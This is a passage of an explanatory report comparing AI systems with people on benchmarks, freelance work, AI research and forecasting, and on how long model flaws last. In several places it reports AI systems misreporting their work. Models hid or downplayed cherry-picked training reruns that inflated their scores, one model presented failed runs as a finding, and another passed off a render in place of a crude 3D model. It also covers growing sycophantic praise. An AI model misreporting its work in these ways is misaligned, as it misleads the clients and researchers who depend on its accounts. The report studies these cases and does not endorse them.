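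Even the standard scores don't clearly show that people do better. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 81%, which is what a model would get if it finished every level with 11% more moves than the baseline. Claude may instead have failed some levels, as many of the human testers did.

People still cost far less. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. A tester cost at most $140 plus the small bonuses for a whole session, and the designers intended each game to take no more than about 20 minutes.

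ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test reasoning, so its games are easy to perceive, whereas the hardest part of the coffee-mug question is seeing what is there. A model can therefore be excellent at learning an unfamiliar game and still miscount the mugs in an ordinary scene.

### Do these failures matter outside tests?

A model will fail much less often on everyday questions than on *Humanity's First Exam*, because the researchers chose questions that trip up models. But the errors in the exam could be hard to notice in practice. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. If someone uses a photograph to count stock and the model reports 23 boxes instead of 24, the number will look reasonable, and they can only find the mistake by counting the boxes again.

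Errors in manipulating text should matter less in practice, because many products let a model write a short program to sort a list or count letters, which the test didn't allow. A program can also count the objects in a picture, but only if they are identified correctly first.

The effort setting may matter more than the choice between two leading models. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, lower than seven other models scored at their highest settings. Its score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 98.3% to 57.2%. A company that uses the low setting to save money can't assume its product will match the model's best published score. When an agent misreads an arrow or button, its later steps can also go wrong.

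### Do they share a cause with false facts?

A model invents a birthday because it is missing a fact, but most of these failures have a different immediate cause. The picture in the coffee-mug question contains everything needed to answer it, so more facts wouldn't help. This problem is closer to the letter-counting errors discussed earlier.

Some errors do resemble false recall. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed the crucial condition. In these cases, a pattern learned in training seems to override the question's actual wording, much as a familiar name can suppress a refusal.

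Models also present both misread pictures and invented facts as plausible statements, with little sign of doubt. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the wrong responses. Claude classified the failures and found some hedging in 39% of those by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether a hedge is a useful warning. Their scoring also gives no credit for admitting that a picture is unclear.

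## At which professional and open-ended work are people still better?

People still do better than AI at most paid freelance projects, and probably at research where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. They have lost their lead in a lot of other expert work, especially where a computer can check the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

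In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the employee who set Claude the task wasn't a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to the model. Human expertise can still contribute to such results less visibly, through the choice of problem, the model's training and the checking of solutions.

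AI is also ahead in some work that a proof checker can't judge. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. For a test called FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley deleted the key contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers and gave AI agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code on 28 of them. But the papers' authors had already chosen the problems and built everything around the missing pieces.

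### Original research

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had devised. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human method, SDPO, as one in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each model got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training AI, to develop a method that beat a strong existing one.

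On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye credit it with 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models wrote up their results as if they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make luck look like improvement. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

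The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments failed. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying one out.

The comparison is harsh on the models because it measures them against SDPO, a published success. Most researchers given the same instructions and the same 3,000 hours would probably have failed to match SDPO too, though nobody tested this.

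In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to directly comparing AI agents with human researchers. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that could mislead a model. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

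The agents handled all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the research went wrong early. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. One of the original authors called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

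The agents also got criticism from an AI reviewer while they worked. The reviewer saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both left more than half of their $3,000 budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

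The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. That could explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores this low. The small sample is a bigger limitation, and Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model.

Despite these failures, AI may be speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

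An agent can save a lot of time without completing a project alone. If AI does half of a team's work almost instantly, the team moves twice as fast while people do the other half. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) notes that people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

The person who maintains a program may reject a change even if it passes every test. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark to assess whether a maintainer would merge a change, meaning accept it into the project. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise earns a weighted score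 for everything it gets right.

Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% when the benchmark came out in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison by Anthropic. This score is an average over its solutions, not the share that a maintainer would merge. Because no solution can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of them met every blocking criterion.

Many of the criteria cover things the request doesn't mention. For example, someone might report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Maintainers also expect contributors to reuse the project's existing code and follow its conventions. Version 2.0 has larger tasks than version 1.1 and puts more weight on thoroughness. Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon 21 points lower and Kimi K3 more than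 26 points lower.

It is unclear how well people would do on this benchmark. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the real project accepted, partly because Cognition's checks often found subtle problems in the accepted code. In one case, an agent found a security hole. So some code that people wrote and merged would probably fail these criteria. The benchmark is good evidence that models fall short of an exacting maintainer's standard, but weak evidence that a typical programmer would beat them.

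### Freelance projects and office work

The best evidence of a human advantage comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including work in architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

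The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the index was released in 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

The professionals did better than Fable 5 on about 84% of the projects. That figure probably overstates the human lead, because the professional's own work sets the standard, and a second professional given the same brief wouldn't match it every time. The July results also don't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer and stronger.

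OpenAI's GDPval produced very different results in 2025. It compared models with professionals from 44 occupations with an average of 14 years of experience. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, human raters preferred the work of the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, in 47% of cases. Around the same time, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects to a professional standard.

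Much of the gap between 47% and 2.5% is probably because GDPval described each task in detail, while freelance clients leave more for the worker to figure out. Many of the freelance projects also require specialised software for 3D design or video. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

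The 47% is now well out of date. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

A newer test, GDPx, covers 11 fields that its designers consider especially valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12%. Later in November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, although it did badly at software engineering. These scores don't by themselves show a human advantage, because experts in one of these fields might do very badly in the other ten.

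Epoch AI also tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee's work. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

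### How direct are the comparisons?

The table shows what people did in each test, what the AI had to work with and who judged the results.

| Test | What people did | What the AI had | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | Published the method the AI had to match | 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet | Measured gain, with write-ups checked by researchers |
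| Unpublished research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Answered the same questions over several months | Six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs, the web | The original authors, who knew an AI had written the papers |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition) | Wrote the reference solutions and grading criteria | The request and the project's code | Criteria written by maintainers |
| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety) | Did the same projects for pay, in a median of about 11.5 hours | Up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, $50 of model use ($150 for Fable 5) | Human evaluators |
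| GDPval in 2025 (Windfall Trust) | Did the same tasks as experienced professionals | Detailed instructions, several attempts | Human raters |
| Epoch's own work (Hong and colleagues) | Do such tasks regularly as part of their jobs | Tools and background material | Epoch's criteria for its staff |

The freelance projects are the only test in which people did the same work as the AI, outsiders judged it, and people did much better. Kirgis and colleagues' results also favour people, but they are based on only two questions. In the other recent tests, the AI fell short of a high standard set by people, and it isn't known how often a typical professional would meet that standard.

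### Why do people still do better?

One explanation is that developers can't easily train a model for goals that are hard to score. Models do best where a program can measure success, which fits the gap Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between verifiable and open-ended work. In experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents tried to improve a fixed measure of training performance. Kirgis and colleagues list the experiments as a case where agents beat the human baseline, but Prime Intellect says none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

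Freelance work is much harder to score automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators had put it at 6.25%. A developer who used such a judge in training would often reward work that only looks good.

But the models failed Epoch's training-method test even though it had a clear numerical goal. Each attempt required an expensive training run, so the models couldn't try thousands of ideas and keep whatever worked. The cost of testing each idea seems to matter as well as the clarity of the goal.

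Some knowledge is also missing from the instructions. A maintainer knows which shortcuts will cause trouble next year, and an experienced researcher knows how much evidence a claim needs. Writing more of this down should help, but it probably won't be enough. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model still put too much information into a graph, while a human designer's version was clean and simple.

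On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects take professionals longer. If each hour of human work added the same independent risk of failure, AI would do much worse on longer projects. Current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game well enough, even when a professional could do so quickly. The research agents also had time and money left when they stopped.

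Agents' failure to notice their mistakes can be fixed in many cases. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that a second agent acting as a demanding client improved the results. Review didn't help Kirgis and colleagues' agents, even though their reviewers correctly identified many of the main flaws. Those agents needed to abandon a bad approach and think of a better one, which is harder than correcting an error in a floor plan.

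Poor feedback and models' weak judgement about when to change course seem to explain more of the human advantage than project length does. The feedback and judgement problems are probably connected, because a model can learn from millions of scored attempts at mathematics problems but gets far less training in judging whether a month of research was worthwhile.

### How much of this is hallucination?

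Most of these failures, such as a cluttered graph or a bug fix that misses a second copy of the bug, don't involve hallucination. Both research papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection even if every sentence in them was true.

One clear exception occurred during a pilot experiment for Epoch. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That was a plausible falsehood stated as fact, though it came from misreading the experiment rather than from a gap in Astra's memory. The claim that no signal inside the table model would work is a less clear exception, because it was unsupported but might be true.

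Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. The inflated training results are closer to lying, because the transcripts show both models recognising that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Still, Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

GPT-5.5 did something similar in a freelance architecture project. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive one with an image generator, but the 3D model it built was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have believed the 3D work was finished.

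Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of deception and found no significant cases. Their agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them when the experiments came out negative. The two studies' results may differ because these agents had no single score to raise, or because the studies mostly used different models. More truthful models would make research easier to check, but they would still need better ideas.

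### Work that stays with people for other reasons

People also keep some work because the law or the customer requires a person. Utah had to waive its rules before an AI system could renew prescriptions, so the earlier lack of AI prescribers was no evidence that doctors were more accurate.

Customers may prefer a person's work even when they can't tell it from AI's. Few people told the Reuters Institute that they were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, but that doesn't show they would find such news worse. A blind comparison can test this by checking whether readers still prefer the journalist's article when they don't know who wrote it. If they do, the journalist has done better work. Otherwise, their preference came from knowing that a person wrote the article.

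OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Hiring figures like these can't show whether clients hire freelancers because they expect a better result or because they want somebody to call when the work goes wrong.

People may set research priorities at AI companies because they have better judgement than the models, but a company could have good reason to keep those decisions in human hands even if the models' judgement were just as good.

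## How long do human advantages last?

Professional forecasters led the best AI forecasting systems by about 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by almost nothing in summer 2026. Many well-known weaknesses of language models have faded just as quickly, but others have hardly changed and a few have worsened.

### Fifty findings tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) studied how long published findings about language models stay true. They repeated 50 findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same test on every model, fitted a trend by release date, and compared the effect size in September 2026 with that in the original paper. They call a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remains.

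By this standard, 22 of the findings (44%) have expired, 17 have weakened, 8 persist and 3 have become stronger. The expired ones are mostly about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. The finding that models invent references has also expired. In 2023, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a reference, though some other models still do. Findings about false answers in niche fields and invented software packages have only weakened.

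The three effects that grew are uneven "random" numbers, models preferring their own output when they act as judges, and praise that follows the user's preferences. However, the finding that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them no longer holds. This fits the earlier distinction between sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, which evidently can move in opposite directions.

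Most of the 50 findings describe flaws in models and don't compare models with people. A model that has stopped inventing references may still write a worse literature review than a librarian would.

### Why 16 months is too short

*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that the findings which no longer hold lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic after six weeks, while their stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

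This average is too low as an estimate for findings in general because it leaves out every finding that still holds. Suppose ten findings came out two years ago, and four of them expired after 6, 12, 18 and 20 months. The average for those four is 14 months. Even if the other six expired today, the average for all ten would be 20 months. In the real data, about 60% of the findings were still visible in new models two years after publication, so the median lifetime is more than two years. The 50 findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, and the newest could be included in the average only if they expired within a year.

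Queen and Zou also chose widely cited findings, which could bias the result in either direction. Developers have good reason to fix well-known flaws, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", so these may disappear sooner than obscure ones. But findings take time to collect citations, and one that stopped being true within weeks may never have been cited enough to include.

Many studies of language models test models that are already old when the results are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 comparative studies and found that the median model was 15.6 months old at publication. Of the studies published in 2026, 69% tested a model at least a year old. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions a study of AI therapy that used GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, among others.

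The delay matters most for claims that people do better than AI. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 journal article reporting that doctoral students "consistently outperform" generative AI on certain life-science questions. The AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which the article acknowledges as a limitation. The result may be sound for GPT-4o, but it is very weak evidence about the models students use now.

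### How forecasters lost their lead

Repeated tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus show that professional forecasters' advantage over AI is shrinking. Metaculus gives ten professionals and a set of bots, or AI systems built for forecasting, the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots.

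On a yes-or-no question, let $b$ be the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and $h$ the probability that the professionals gave. The bots' head-to-head score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{h}.$$

A score of −20 could mean that the professionals gave the outcome an 80% chance and the bots gave it 65.5%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 79.8%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
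|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935. The result is a statistical tie, but either side could be ahead by several points.

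Metaculus saw "no clear trend" in the first four tournaments, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected the professionals to stay ahead. The series has no scores for the second half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the lead shrank gradually or almost at once.

The tie also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

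Better general models explain only part of the recent progress. Much of it seems to come from people who build systems specifically for forecasting. Metaculus enters its own bots in its bot tournament, and these give a standard model a simple prompt and a summary of the news. One of them won in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, according to Metaculus. The spring 2026 winner ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts.

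The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, is open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won (AFP, October 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but by August he thought they were close (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

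Rankings in the Cup can make an ordinary bot look better than it is, because most people answer few of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, in the top 3% of 1,130 people. It was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. The September result still stands, since a winner has to beat the people who answer most of the questions as well.

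Evidence from another test, ForecastBench, is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, but the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the comparison fundamentally flawed and says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients. But Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and it concedes that its sample is small. It also says that Metaculus' professionals win "by a large margin", which was true in spring 2025 but not in 2026.

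Good Judgment's better objection is that the questions are short-term. Metaculus' tournaments ask about events a few months away at most, so they don't show whether AI would match people on questions about the next decade, which nobody will be able to score for years.

### What the closed gaps have in common

Forecasting was a favourable task for AI developers because every question ends with an outcome to score forecasts against, and there are thousands of old questions to practise on. Developers could also make money from it. Metaculus offered bot makers $50,000 in prizes in spring 2026, and one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Scores have also risen steeply on AA-Omniscience and ARC-AGI-3, which have exact scoring and public leaderboards.

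But clear scoring isn't enough. Models' random numbers have become less evenly spread, even though this is easy to check. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) similarly found that 27 of 44 models, when asked to pick a word, answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Few customers care about these quirks, so developers have little reason to fix them. A clear score also helps less when each attempt is expensive, as in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method.

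Developers' attention isn't enough to fix a flaw either. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it praised even harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings. Every developer has known about the problem since then, but praise tailored to users' preferences has still increased.

This is probably because developers can score one form of sycophancy more easily than the other. They can use an answer key to check whether a model has abandoned a correct answer, but they have no such key for how much praise a poem deserves, and people tend to like praise for their own poems.

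Research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas, is also hard to score. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well AI agents' choices of ideas and citations matched those of human researchers. The 2025 models scored 26% on ideas and 22% on citations, far below the human level. The 2026 models did better on citations (28%) but worse on ideas (14%).

These results probably exaggerate the human advantage. The agents could search only papers published up to 2025, while the human researchers may have read newer work. An idea could also be good even if no human researcher had it. Still, plenty of published papers are available for training, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the low scores. Papers show which ideas researchers pursued, but seldom which ones they rejected or why they rejected them.

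Human advantages therefore seem most likely to last where the work is hard to score, or where the available score rewards the wrong thing. An advantage could still end suddenly if someone finds a better way to score the work.

### Two expectations

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

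The reasoning behind such forecasts is that faster AI research should produce better AI, which speeds up research further. Improved training methods could then close the remaining gaps, including in work that is hard to score.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. If the gap they see between verifiable and open-ended work keeps growing, AI could do nearly all of a laboratory's programming and experiments while people still had to decide which results were worth pursuing. Progress would then depend increasingly on those decisions.

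The disagreement is mostly about whether AI's skill at work that is easy to score carries over to work that isn't. Forecasting offers some support for the view that human advantages will fade sooner, since AI caught up with people at it even though weighing evidence about politics takes judgement. But forecasting is easier to score than setting a research agenda, because it produces numbers that can be checked against events.

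### What would tell them apart

Open-ended work that people judge without knowing who did it would provide more useful evidence for deciding between these views. More proofs of famous conjectures wouldn't help, because under both views we should expect rapid progress wherever a computer can check the result.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest. Its best automation rate rose from 2.5% in 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Over another period of the same length, the rate would reach about 29% if it rose by the same number of percentage points, or about 58% if the odds of success grew by the same factor. The higher figure is roughly what one would expect if AI were as good as human professionals, since two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time on average. If the rate stalled near 20% while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, that would favour the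 slower view.

Another test would repeat Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with more unpublished research questions and with reviewers who didn't know which papers came from AI. If reviewers rated the agents' papers as highly as the researchers' own across 50 questions, it would be hard to argue that people are still better at choosing and abandoning ideas.

The amount by which AI research speeds up also limits how much of the work people can still be doing. If people keep a share $s$ of the original work and do it no faster than before, the whole process can speed up by a factor of at most $1/s$. A twentyfold speedup would therefore leave them at most 5% of that work, unless AI also helped them do their part faster. The speedup would have to be measured by the rate of useful discoveries, because the number of experiments or lines of code can rise without producing more of them.

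Waiting to see what happens will only partly settle disagreements about how long human advantages last. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and a sceptic gives 5%. If it happens, the evidence favours the forecaster by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.9 to one. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would make that second result even weaker evidence.
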